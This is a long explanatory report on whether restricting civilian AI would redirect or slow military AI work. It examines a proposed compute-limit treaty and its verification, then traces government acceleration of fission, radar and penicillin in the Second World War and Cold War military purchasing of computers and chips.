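
### Checking compliance

Armies might ignore a general restriction that nobody can check. The treaty draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure training. This limit is low by current standards, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and that limit would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be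 in a declared facility open to international inspectors. The rule covers all such clusters in a country, so a defence ministry would have to keep even its classified ones in facilities that inspectors could visit.

The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so sixteen hidden chips running at full speed would need about two years to reach the banned level. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the same hidden chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. The proposal therefore also restricts research, which inspectors would check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The agreement would limit the growth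 of military AI but let armed forces keep using existing models.

Other work on verification gives reasons for caution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors, cameras and staff interviews at chip factories, along with shared export controls, but warns that such controls may not survive if a country later decides to break the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* lists intrusive monitoring and legal loopholes as major obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. Such monitoring would be hardest to accept at military sites, where inspectors might learn things unrelated to AI.

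Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. Later they would jointly test verification methods and notify each other of major training runs, before agreeing to binding limits.

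### What each view predicts

The predictions differ most for a civilian-only restriction. Each entry in the table compares military work with what would have happened without the restriction.

| View | Civilian-only restriction | General restriction that inspectors can check | General restriction that nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Military effort rises | Little or no rise | Military effort rises in secret |
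| Dependence on civilian industry | Military progress slows | Military progress slows | Military progress slows if companies obey |
| Design of the rule | Military effort rises if the state thinks the technology vital | Military effort falls | Secret work continues if the state thinks the technology vital |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Armies can still build superintelligence | Development stops if the rule is global and states enforce it | Any secret project could still kill everyone |

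Spending figures alone could not show whether restricting civilian AI moves development to defence or slows military work too. An army that loses its suppliers may spend more on AI and still end up with worse systems than it would otherwise have had, so a test has to measure both effort and results.

The design view is harder to refute because its supporters can explain almost any outcome by saying that the state thought the technology was vital or that inspection was weak. To test the view, someone would have to assess both factors before seeing whether military work grew.

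### Where the sides part

Four disagreements separate these views, and historical evidence bears on all of them.

1. Does military demand create technologies, or only bring them sooner? Grace uses penicillin to show how weak ordinary incentives can be. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial disease killed about 300,000 Americans a year. A believer in military demand could use the same dates to argue that war supplied the missing push. If armies only accelerate what others would have developed anyway, a ban on civilians removes much of what they build on.

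2. Has restricted civilian work in fact moved to armies? The lists of Grace and Maas show that technologies can stall, but mostly lack a separate record of civilian and military effort before and after a restriction.

3. Can anyone bind armies? Yudkowsky and Soares think so, provided that leaders fear for their own lives and inspectors can find the chips. Belrose and Amir expect states to stay out of an agreement or to distrust each other too much to keep it. A treaty that fails only sometimes might still delay military work, but for Yudkowsky and Soares a single failure could be fatal.

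4. Could armed forces develop frontier AI alone? In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that officials will come to see AI as "an utterly decisive military technology", much as a growing belief in the atomic bomb led to the Manhattan Project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* considers such a takeover costly and unnecessary. Both describe a state that can still draw on a large commercial industry, which a civilian-only restriction would take away.

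## How governments sped up fission, radar and penicillin in the Second World War

Both sides of the argument accept that a state can speed up a technology it wants badly enough. Some of the best records of this come from the Second World War, when the United States and Britain turned three recent discoveries into working products within about four years. No restriction on civilian work prompted these programmes, but they show how quickly scientists, firms and materials can move to military work.

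### Fission: from a calculation to a decision

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists soon saw that each split released neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction. It was much less clear whether anyone could make a bomb this way. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7% is the lighter isotope uranium-235, which splits more readily. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's first public account of the bomb project, reports that by the spring of 1940 experiments had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible, but were even further from disproving it.

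Roosevelt responded to the warning from Szilard and Einstein by setting up a committee in October 1939, but its first grant, in February 1940, was only $6,000. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, notes that private foundations paid for most of the American work on fission in 1939 and 1940.

Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, made the case for a bomb. Peierls had already published a theory of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of uranium but escape through its surface, so a larger lump loses a smaller proportion of them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235.

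The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* put the critical mass of uranium-235 at about one pound. It predicted an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. Frisch and Peierls could not reliably estimate the cost of separating the uranium-235 but called it "certainly not prohibitive" (Nuclear Museum copy). *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that their analysis was fundamentally sound but their estimate of the critical mass was far too low. This error made the bomb look easier to build than it was.

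In July 1941 a British government committee code-named MAUD estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that one could be ready in about two years. It argued that nobody would want to be "caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities", in the text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum. The committee had little evidence about Germany. It knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, which is useful in some nuclear reactors, but thought the heavy water unlikely to be of immediate value in the war.

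The MAUD report changed minds in Washington. Two American reviews earlier that summer had predicted no early results, and according to the first, a bomb could not be ready before 1945. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior government science adviser, had wanted to shelve uranium research for the rest of the war. By September, after seeing plans for a definite weapon, he had reversed his position. The Nuclear Museum (2014) quotes him as saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

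On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt. The president told him to move as fast as possible but not to begin production without further permission. The following month another American review estimated the critical mass at 2 to 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. On 28 December 1942, a year after the United States entered the war, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants and a budget of $500 million.

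The US government committed to producing plutonium before the science was complete. On 1 December 1942, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the atomic bomb project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago.

### Why the project followed several routes at once

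A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Scientists knew how to produce tiny amounts of each, but with the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram of uranium-235. Fermi's first reactor would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb, according to Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022). The project therefore mainly involved trying to scale up methods that worked in a laboratory.

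| Route | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends the path of lighter atoms more than that of heavier ones | Full-scale plant, with repeated breakdowns |
| Gaseous diffusion | The lighter isotope passes more readily through a porous barrier | Full-scale plant, with a smaller role after barrier problems |
| Centrifuge | Rapid spinning separates a gas of lighter and heavier atoms | Cancellation in November 1942 |
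| Liquid thermal diffusion | The lighter isotope collects near a hot wall | Rejection in 1940, revival in 1944 |
| Plutonium | A reactor makes plutonium, and chemists then extract it | Full-scale plant at Hanford, Washington |

In May 1942 the managers of the American atomic bomb project could not tell which method of making fissile material would work best, so they recommended pushing four of them towards production. That November they cancelled the centrifuge and moved the other three to full scale without the usual pilot plants.

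Testing several methods at once saves time but wastes money, as an invented example shows. Suppose three methods each take two years to test and each has an independent 50% chance of success. A government that tries them one at a time, stopping at the first success, pays for 1.75 attempts and waits 3.5 years on average. If it starts all three together, it pays for three attempts but gets a result in two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5% either way. The government pays about 70% more and saves an average of eighteen months, or four years if the first two methods would have failed. That is a poor bargain for most products but can be a good one when a government believes that an enemy may finish first.

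The project also benefited from having several routes because Groves could combine methods that were inadequate alone. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, vacuum tanks leaked and magnet coils short-circuited. Groves shut down the first production unit in December 1943, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant still lacked a satisfactory barrier. Groves therefore turned to thermal diffusion, which the navy had developed separately after the project's planners rejected it. He gave a contractor 90 days to bring into operation a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in the navy's. The new plant's slightly enriched uranium could then feed the electromagnetic machines. Because a method that looked redundant in 1942 had become useful two years later, it is hard to say how much of the duplication was waste.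 Skipping the pilot plants also meant that the engineers discovered many faults only after they had built the full-size equipment.

The project's priority gave it materials as well as money. When there was not enough copper for the magnets, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending from 1942 to 1945 at $1.89 billion, while Gosling gives about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Both figures are at least 18 times the top of the 1941 estimate, which covered only uranium separation. In the Brookings breakdown, less than 4% of the total went to research and development and another 4% to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Building and running the plants took most of the rest. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the peak workforce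 at 130,000. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August, three years and ten months after Roosevelt's instruction to Bush.

### Germany, and others that knew the same science

German chemists had discovered fission, and from the spring of 1940 much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. But in 1942 German officials judged that a bomb would not be ready in time to be used in the war, and they never gave the work the priority it had in America. Gosling writes that the German government largely failed to form a coherent strategy, and that its scientists were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

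American leaders could not count on a quick result either. In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 but were unlikely sooner. Roosevelt paid for the plants anyway. The two governments had access to the same basic science but judged differently whether a bomb was worth the wait, which helps explain why only one built it.

Government decisions do not fully explain why the United States was the country that built the bomb. It also had spare industrial capacity, and two oceans protected its factories. The British concluded that a bomb was feasible before the Americans did, but they could not spare the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival, and reluctantly accepted American leadership. Japan's bomb programme lost its priority as shortages grew. A different decision in Berlin in 1942 might have produced a larger German programme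 that still failed.

A mistaken fear of a German bomb helped to start the American programme. An Allied intelligence mission did not dispel that fear until 1944, and the programme continued afterwards. In April 1945, Groves argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help to win the existing war sooner and that a continued American lead would make the country's future much safer.

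The judgement could also spread to other countries. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the bomb project from British discussions of the MAUD report. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Buying research by contract

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush asked Roosevelt for a National Defense Research Committee, and the president agreed in less than ten minutes. A year later Roosevelt placed it within a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also pay for engineering development and medical research. Bush ran the fission work through this civilian organization, which also managed radar and penicillin, until the Army took over fission in May 1943.

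Bush and his colleagues decided to pay universities and companies for research instead of building a large government laboratory. The US government had previously funded little outside research except in agriculture, so they had to invent most of the procedures. Gross and Sampat describe how these worked for weapons research:

1. Specialists at the agency, often working with military officers, defined a problem and proposed a contractor, a budget and a timetable.
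2. A committee voted on proposals each week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests immediately.
3. Contractors almost always began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.
4. The contract stated the problem in general terms and set a date for a final report, but left the method to the researchers.
5. Contracts often lasted about six months, and the agency expected to renew them if the work went well.

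The government paid for research on a problem, with no guarantee of a finished device, so it carried much of the risk of failure. It also reimbursed overheads such as buildings and administration, which made the work easier for universities and companies to accept.

Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign, since they were lending their best researchers at cost and could lose the right to use the results in their own businesses. The agency then offered companies the first right to a patent in return for a free licence for military use. It kept the stricter terms where it had paid for much of the equipment and staff, as with radar, and extended them to fission once a bomb looked possible.

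The Office of Scientific Research and Development and its predecessor spent $6.2 million in the financial year 1940–41 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. The total eventually reached $536 million, across more than 2,500 contracts. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, the work had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists.

Those percentages support one premise of the redirection argument, that talent can move quickly to military work. But these scientists moved because the government offered money and laboratories, and later because friends and relatives were fighting, not because a ban had forced them out of civilian research. The agency also helped its contractors' staff avoid conscription. Engineers who had just lost their jobs to a peacetime law might be less willing to do military work.

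Gross and Sampat also warn that much of the agency's history comes from people who worked for it, some of whom wanted to influence science policy after the war. These insiders' accounts of how smoothly it ran need some caution.

### Radar: one laboratory and many manufacturers

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and detecting the reflections. Engineers understood this before the war, and Britain had a chain of coastal stations that used long waves and large aerials. A set that could fit in an aircraft and pick out small targets needed microwaves, which are much shorter, but existing equipment could not produce them with enough power.

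British physicists overcame this problem in early 1940 with the cavity magnetron, in which electrons sweeping past hollow chambers in a metal block generate powerful microwaves. That autumn a mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought a magnetron to the United States, along with blueprints and prototypes of other inventions. Britain received American technical secrets in exchange.

By then, German air attacks on Poland, France and London had convinced American scientific leaders that the Allies could not win without breaking Germany's control of the air. Bush's committee chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a new microwave laboratory, partly because it had people with relevant experience and was close to an airport and the sea. They called it the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose. About 20 scientists started work on 10 November 1940, several months before the contract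 was final. By January they were testing a radar set on the roof, and in February the army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft.

The laboratory grew to about 4,000 people and supported research on more than 100 radar systems. Unlike the fission project's managers, its managers kept most microwave work in one place and improved one design after another, since the magnetron had already settled the main technical uncertainty. When someone suggested dividing the laboratory among several universities, the committee decided this would make it less efficient and create security problems.

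Radar proved harder to manufacture than the scientists had expected. They had planned to give companies a working model to copy, but few firms had the skills or facilities, and those that did were busy with other war orders. So the companies sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device before preparing it for production. Laboratory staff later followed their designs into the factories. Some also went to military bases and the front, where users without expert help often tested equipment badly or drew the wrong conclusions from its faults. By 1943 much of the laboratory's work had moved from invention to engineering, production and deployment.

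By 1945 the American armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, more than the entire atomic bomb project cost, and had spent another $300 million on equipment to jam enemy radar. OSRD's radar research had cost only $28 million by April 1943. As with fission, research was a small part of the spending, but with radar a reliable military buyer gave many firms a reason to learn how to make the equipment.

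### Penicillin: military demand and commercial factories

By 1941 Howard Florey's team at Oxford had purified penicillin but could not make enough to test it properly. The mould needed air, so the researchers grew it in hundreds of small vessels. British drug companies had no capacity to spare, so that June Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley travelled to the United States for help.

The US Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, improved penicillin production in two ways. Its staff fed the mould corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of starch manufacture, which greatly increased the yield. The strain that manufacturers eventually used came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a market. It produced six times as much penicillin as Alexander Fleming's original, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, a medical history of the drug.

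Deep-tank fermentation allowed penicillin to be mass-produced. Workers pumped air through large tanks of liquid so that the mould could grow throughout, not only at the surface. Occupational Health & Safety's *ACS Honors Pfizer for WWII Penicillin Innovation* (2008) reports that the American Chemical Society credited Pfizer with developing this process for penicillin. As *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes, companies already grew moulds in large vats to make citric acid for soft drinks and canned food, and Pfizer had used a mould for this since 1919. The military programme could move quickly because the civilian food industry had already learned how to grow mould in bulk.

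The US government helped develop penicillin because infection threatened its soldiers' lives, and the existing sulfa drugs were often toxic and did little for many battlefield injuries. Its medical research committee urged Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to take part. They were reluctant at first, but ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor several company heads agreed to cooperate with the government and one another, according to MIT Technology Review. Officials shared technical information among the firms and obtained waivers from competition law, which might otherwise have prevented the agreement. The War Production Board, which allocated scarce industrial goods, helped the firms get equipment and eventually recruited about 20 companies.

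Unlike the bomb's contractors, the penicillin companies invested much of their own money. The government was also supporting attempts to make penicillin artificially, without growing mould, so a company that built an expensive fermentation plant could lose its investment if the chemists succeeded. This risk reportedly slowed construction. Parallel work brings success sooner on average when the state pays for every route, but companies investing their own money may wait if a better route seems possible. Chemists did not find a practical way to synthesise penicillin during the war, and the government closed that programme after fermentation succeeded.

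In 1942 American firms were making about 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough to treat roughly 40 people at about one million units each. The annual figures below come from HistoryNet, and the last column assumes the same rough dose per patient.

| Year | American output, in billions of units | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,633 | 1.6 million |
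| 1945 | 7,052 | 7.1 million |

Sources differ on some of these numbers. MIT Technology Review gives slightly more than 6,800 billion units for 1945. Gross and Sampat give only 425 million for December 1943, which is hard to reconcile with the 1943 total. Output grew rapidly that year, yet this figure would put its last month far below the monthly average. In 1944, Time's *Science* column reported that output in May had been 100 billion units, 250 times the level a year earlier. That implies 400 million in May 1943, so the 425 million figure probably belongs to the middle of that year.

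Penicillin was saving soldiers by May 1943, according to the Army Service Forces' *ASF Monthly Report, Section 7, Health* (1943). A year later, manufacturers had enough for all the Allied wounded in the Normandy landings. The price fell from $20 a dose in July 1943 to $0.55 three years later, as the USDA's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics* records.

### What made the acceleration possible

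The time between the decision to press ahead and the first use of each technology varied with how much remained to be done.

| Programme | Starting point | Decision to press ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Laboratory experiments and a calculation | October 1941 | Use in August 1945, after 3 years and 10 months |
| Microwave radar | Established radar principles and a working magnetron | Autumn 1940 | Test set by January 1941, with production and deployment well under way by 1943 |
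| Penicillin | A purified drug and existing fermentation methods | Second half of 1941 | Use on army patients by May 1943, and supply for Normandy in June 1944 |

All three programmes started from a known principle. Conant later said that basic research should be done before a crisis. The bomb went furthest beyond what experiments had shown, needed the most money and took the longest. The military wanted synthetic penicillin as urgently as natural penicillin, but chemists began without knowing the molecule's structure and, even with funding, did not make it in time.

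The government also looks better at creating technology than it was, because it favoured projects that were already close to success. Bush put the bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the rockets would be used only in a later war. A search for malaria drugs tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and led to chloroquine, but chloroquine became an important treatment only after the war. Until then, troops relied on atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war.

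The military also knew what it wanted from each project: a bomb that an aircraft could carry, radar that could find aircraft and ships, and a drug that could treat infected wounds. Managers could therefore drop a method that would take too long and accept one that was good enough. General MacArthur, for example, ordered his troops to take the antimalarial drug atabrine despite its unpleasant side effects, once tests had shown that it was safe and effective.

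Finally, the state was the dominant buyer and could give its projects priority for scarce goods. This was clearest for the bomb, which had no other customer. Penicillin was a partial exception because the companies also expected a civilian market, but officials still controlled much of the early supply and helped decide who got equipment. The state could not put every project first, and at times penicillin researchers had to compete for equipment with the laboratories building the bomb.

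## How Cold War military buyers shaped computers and chips, and where their money failed

After 1945 the American armed forces kept paying for research and also became the first large customers for computers and microchips. Selling products to the military left firms with more of the early risk than wartime research contracts had, but firms that expected military orders were willing to take it.

Early orders matter most when a product becomes cheaper to make with practice, as semiconductor devices such as transistors and chips did. Each doubling of the total number made cut production costs by 20% to 30%, according to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011).

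Suppose a chip costs $100 to make once a firm has produced 1,000 of them, commercial customers will pay at most $20, and each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 25%. The cost falls to $20 only when the firm has made about 48,000 chips, and until then every commercial sale loses money. If an air force needs the chip for a missile and pays the full cost of the 47,000 chips in between, the firm can then sell to commercial customers without a loss.

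The armed forces needed more reliable electronics and were willing to pay extra for them. A 1952 study found that faults in vacuum tubes, the fragile glass devices that transistors later replaced, kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a RAND study of the industry, reports that military customers wanted light parts that rarely failed and could survive heat and radiation. They paid about twice as much per device as private customers in the middle and late 1950s. The historian Leslie Berlin says in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) that the Pentagon "was willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit".

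Officials mostly favoured established electronics companies for research contracts, but Mowery notes that procurement contracts often went to newer ones. In 1959 new semiconductor companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22% of federal research contracts in the field, but they made 63% of all semiconductor sales. Mowery considers the procurement contracts at least as important to the industry as the research money.

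### Computers: Whirlwind and SAGE

The federal government financed most of the first American digital computers, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Most of these machines cost less than $1 million, but Whirlwind, which MIT engineers had running by 1951, cost $4–5 million.

The Navy started Whirlwind during the Second World War as a flight simulator that could imitate any type of aircraft. A simulator has to respond as the pilot moves the controls, so the computer had to work in real time. Existing memory was too slow, so the project's engineers developed magnetic-core memory, which stored each binary digit in a small ring by magnetising it in one direction or the other. According to the Computer History Museum's *Whirlwind*, the later air-defence system SAGE adopted this memory, the video display and real-time operation. Core memory also kept its contents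 when the power was off, and computer makers used it for about twenty years.

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was the Air Force's network for defending North America against bombers. Its computers had to detect hostile aircraft, choose interceptors and calculate the paths of anti-aircraft missiles while radar data kept arriving. Each centre had two computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Ruttan's *Military Procurement and Technology Development* (2005) says IBM built 54 machines for the system. The total cost is uncertain. History-Computer's *5 Facts about SAGE Computer System* puts it at $8–12 billion, and even the lower figure would be roughly four times the cost of the Manhattan Project, without adjusting for inflation.

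IBM learned how to build large computers that many people could use at once and that responded immediately. It drew on this experience when it developed the SABRE reservation system with American Airlines. An airline clerk looking for a seat, like an air-defence officer tracking a bomber, needs a shared record that is accurate and up to date.

SAGE also trained programmers at a time when academic computer science barely existed. The company that wrote most of SAGE's software had to follow Air Force pay scales, so it encouraged staff to leave for other jobs. One SAGE programmer said in the early 1980s that a large data-processing project of the 1970s would probably have included at least one SAGE veteran. Ohio State University's *The emergence of graphics technology* describes how Whirlwind and SAGE also helped to start computer graphics by making the screen a practical display and introducing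 the light pen.

These benefits did not depend on how well SAGE defended the country. By the time the Air Force finished it, the main Soviet threat was shifting from bombers to ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

Military orders were only part of the reason for IBM's success, as the company also had decades of experience with mechanical tabulating machines and an established sales force. But even a modest government order could influence its plans. When IBM was deciding whether to put its 650 computer into full development, it forecast 250 sales, 50 of them to the government. It eventually sold 1,800. Between 1949 and 1959, federal funds paid for 59% of the computer research at seven leading companies, including IBM. By 1966, however, the government had no more than 10% of the computers installed in the country.

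### ARPANET and the nuclear war story

ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, came from research funding rather than a large order for a finished product. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later DARPA, supported 17 academic, industrial and government computer centres. Their machines were expensive and could not easily exchange information. ARPA wanted researchers at one centre to be able to use another's computers. According to Ruttan, the idea appealed to ARPA's managers because it would open a new area of computer science and save money on equipment.

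The Pentagon built ARPANET as a way to share computers. People who believe it was built to survive a nuclear war are confusing it with earlier work by Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, who had looked for a communications system that could keep working after a nuclear attack. Baran proposed dividing messages into small packets that could travel by different routes, and ARPANET worked in the same way.

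Several university researchers resisted connecting their own machines to the network, but ARPA paid for their work, so its project manager, Lawrence Roberts, could insist. To make them finish, he promised a public demonstration. The demonstration, in October 1972, persuaded sceptics in the computer and telephone industries that packet switching could become a commercial technology.

Even so, AT&T declined to take over the network. The Defense Communications Agency began running it in 1975 and tried to turn it towards military operations. In 1982 the Pentagon decided to separate a secure military network, MILNET, from the research network. Neither ARPA nor the designers had foreseen that people would mainly use the technology for personal and commercial email. ARPA could keep paying for a network with no commercial buyer, which a company would have found hard to justify.

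### Chips: missiles and the Apollo spacecraft

Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better switches and amplifiers for telephones, not in response to military demand. According to Slomovic, Bell's managers were so worried the armed forces would classify it that they waited until a week before the public announcement to tell them.

The armed forces chose to spread the technology instead. In 1951 Bell held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. From 1956 an antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its semiconductor patents cheaply to anyone. Many firms could therefore enter the industry that the military bought from.

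By the late 1950s the services wanted to shrink electronic equipment and reduce the number of connections between parts, because many of those connections failed. The Navy's Tinkertoy project spent about $5 million on assembling small circuits automatically. It worked, but new ways of making transistors overtook it. The Army spent $26 million on the Micromodule programme, the Army and Navy both worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics". None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit, or chip, which combines many components on one piece of semiconductor.

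Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working integrated circuit in 1958. The government had not paid for his research, but his company had the military market in mind. The following year Robert Noyce of Fairchild found a way to manufacture such circuits in volume. The Air Force had backed a different method, molecular electronics, and kept that programme going, but it also gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop Kilby's.

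Commercial customers were slower to accept chips. In 1960 IBM was the largest private buyer for every major semiconductor company, but it decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the guidance computer of its Apollo moon programme. The Air Force soon did the same for Minuteman II, a long-range nuclear missile. Both accepted the risk of a new technology because they needed small, light guidance computers.

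According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20–30 each, a total of $4–6 million. By 1965 Minuteman II had become the largest user of chips. That April, BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported that one division of North American Aviation, the company responsible for the missile's guidance system, had ordered $16 million of chips. The order equalled a fifth of the industry's shipments for the year, although delivery may have taken more than a year.

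The table uses Slomovic's figures for American shipments of integrated circuits, in millions of dollars. The government figures for the first three years are estimates.

| Year | Total | To the government | To everyone else | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
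| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Mowery puts the government share at only 55% in 1965, so the exact timing of the decline is uncertain. In the figures above, government purchases rose every year, but civilian purchases rose faster and overtook them in 1967.

Falling prices explain much of the civilian growth. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) projected that the average price of a chip would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970, or about 35% a year. The projection shows what the industry expected while the government was still its main customer. The price of silicon transistors had fallen more slowly, by an average of about 22% a year. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reports that Texas Instruments charged $23.95 for one in 1954 and reached its target of $2.50 only in 1963.

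If each doubling of output cut costs by 20% to 30%, a twentyfold fall in cost would take roughly eight to thirteen doublings. The first few cost the least because they require so few chips. Through 1964 the government bought $54 million worth of the $61 million in chips shipped. This was a small sum for a missile programme, but it paid for most of the industry's early experience in making chips.

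Military contracts also spread knowledge of how to make chips. The armed forces worried that a single supplier might fail, so they required a second company that could make an identical product. Firms therefore had to exchange designs and enough detail about their manufacturing methods to make matching parts. New companies benefited because a large customer was more willing to buy from them if an established firm could supply the same part.

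### The nuclear-powered aircraft

From 1946 to 1961 the US government spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. The Air Force wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. In a jet engine, burning fuel heats the air, and engineers hoped to use a reactor instead. The main difficulty was protecting the crew. A reactor needs heavy shielding to absorb its radiation, and every extra ton of shielding requires a larger aircraft and a more powerful reactor. (The Navy succeeded with reactors in submarines, which can carry far more weight.)

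Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, and a modified B-36 bomber carried a working reactor on test flights. The bomber's ordinary engines propelled it, though, and no aircraft ever flew under nuclear power. The government had supported two designs, one that heated air directly in the reactor and one that used liquid metal to carry heat to the engines. Parallel work had helped the Manhattan Project, but both aircraft designs needed a shield, so supporting two gave little protection against the shielding problem they shared.

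President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme in March 1961, telling Congress that a militarily useful aircraft remained a very remote possibility. By then the Air Force could threaten distant targets with ballistic missiles and with bombers that refuelled in flight.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993, had the broader aim of building machines that could see, reason and advise people in battle. It was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort to build computers that could reason. American officials feared that Japan, already a strong competitor in memory chips, would take the lead in computing as well.

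In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the programme's cost at about $1 billion over the decade, on top of DARPA's ordinary spending on computing. The plan linked work on chips, computer designs and artificial intelligence to three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to develop the underlying technology broadly, while DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications that would persuade Congress to fund it.

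The vehicle followed roads in tests, but shadows and changes in the light could confuse its vision system. The pilot's assistant worked in simulations but never became standard equipment. Naval planning tools came closer to practical use, with trials at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme did not achieve machine intelligence. By the early 1990s DARPA had shifted its emphasis to high-performance computing, as Matthijs Maas describes.

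Strategic Computing still produced useful results. American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* credits it with important advances in parallel computing, where many processors work on a problem at once, and in expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. It also absorbed an earlier DARPA programme on chip-design software. That work helped companies design chips without owning a factory, as Nvidia later did.

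### Why some programmes worked

The managers of Apollo and Minuteman II took a real risk on integrated circuits, but by 1962 they had working ones to test. SAGE's designers also had a working computer, Whirlwind. The remaining problems were mostly reliability, manufacturing and cost, which large orders help to solve. Strategic Computing's engineers did not have a vision system that worked reliably at any price, so there was no product whose cost large orders could bring down.

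A known scientific principle was not enough either. Ground tests had proved that reactor heat could turn a jet engine, but nobody had designed a whole aircraft that was both safe for its crew and useful in war.

It also mattered whether the buyer specified a method or only a purpose. The armed forces wanted small, reliable circuits and could accept any method that produced them, so the failure of Micromodule or molecular electronics did not leave them without chips. The nuclear aircraft's sponsors specified the method as well as the purpose. When missiles offered another way to reach distant targets, the programme could not switch to them, and the government had to cancel it.

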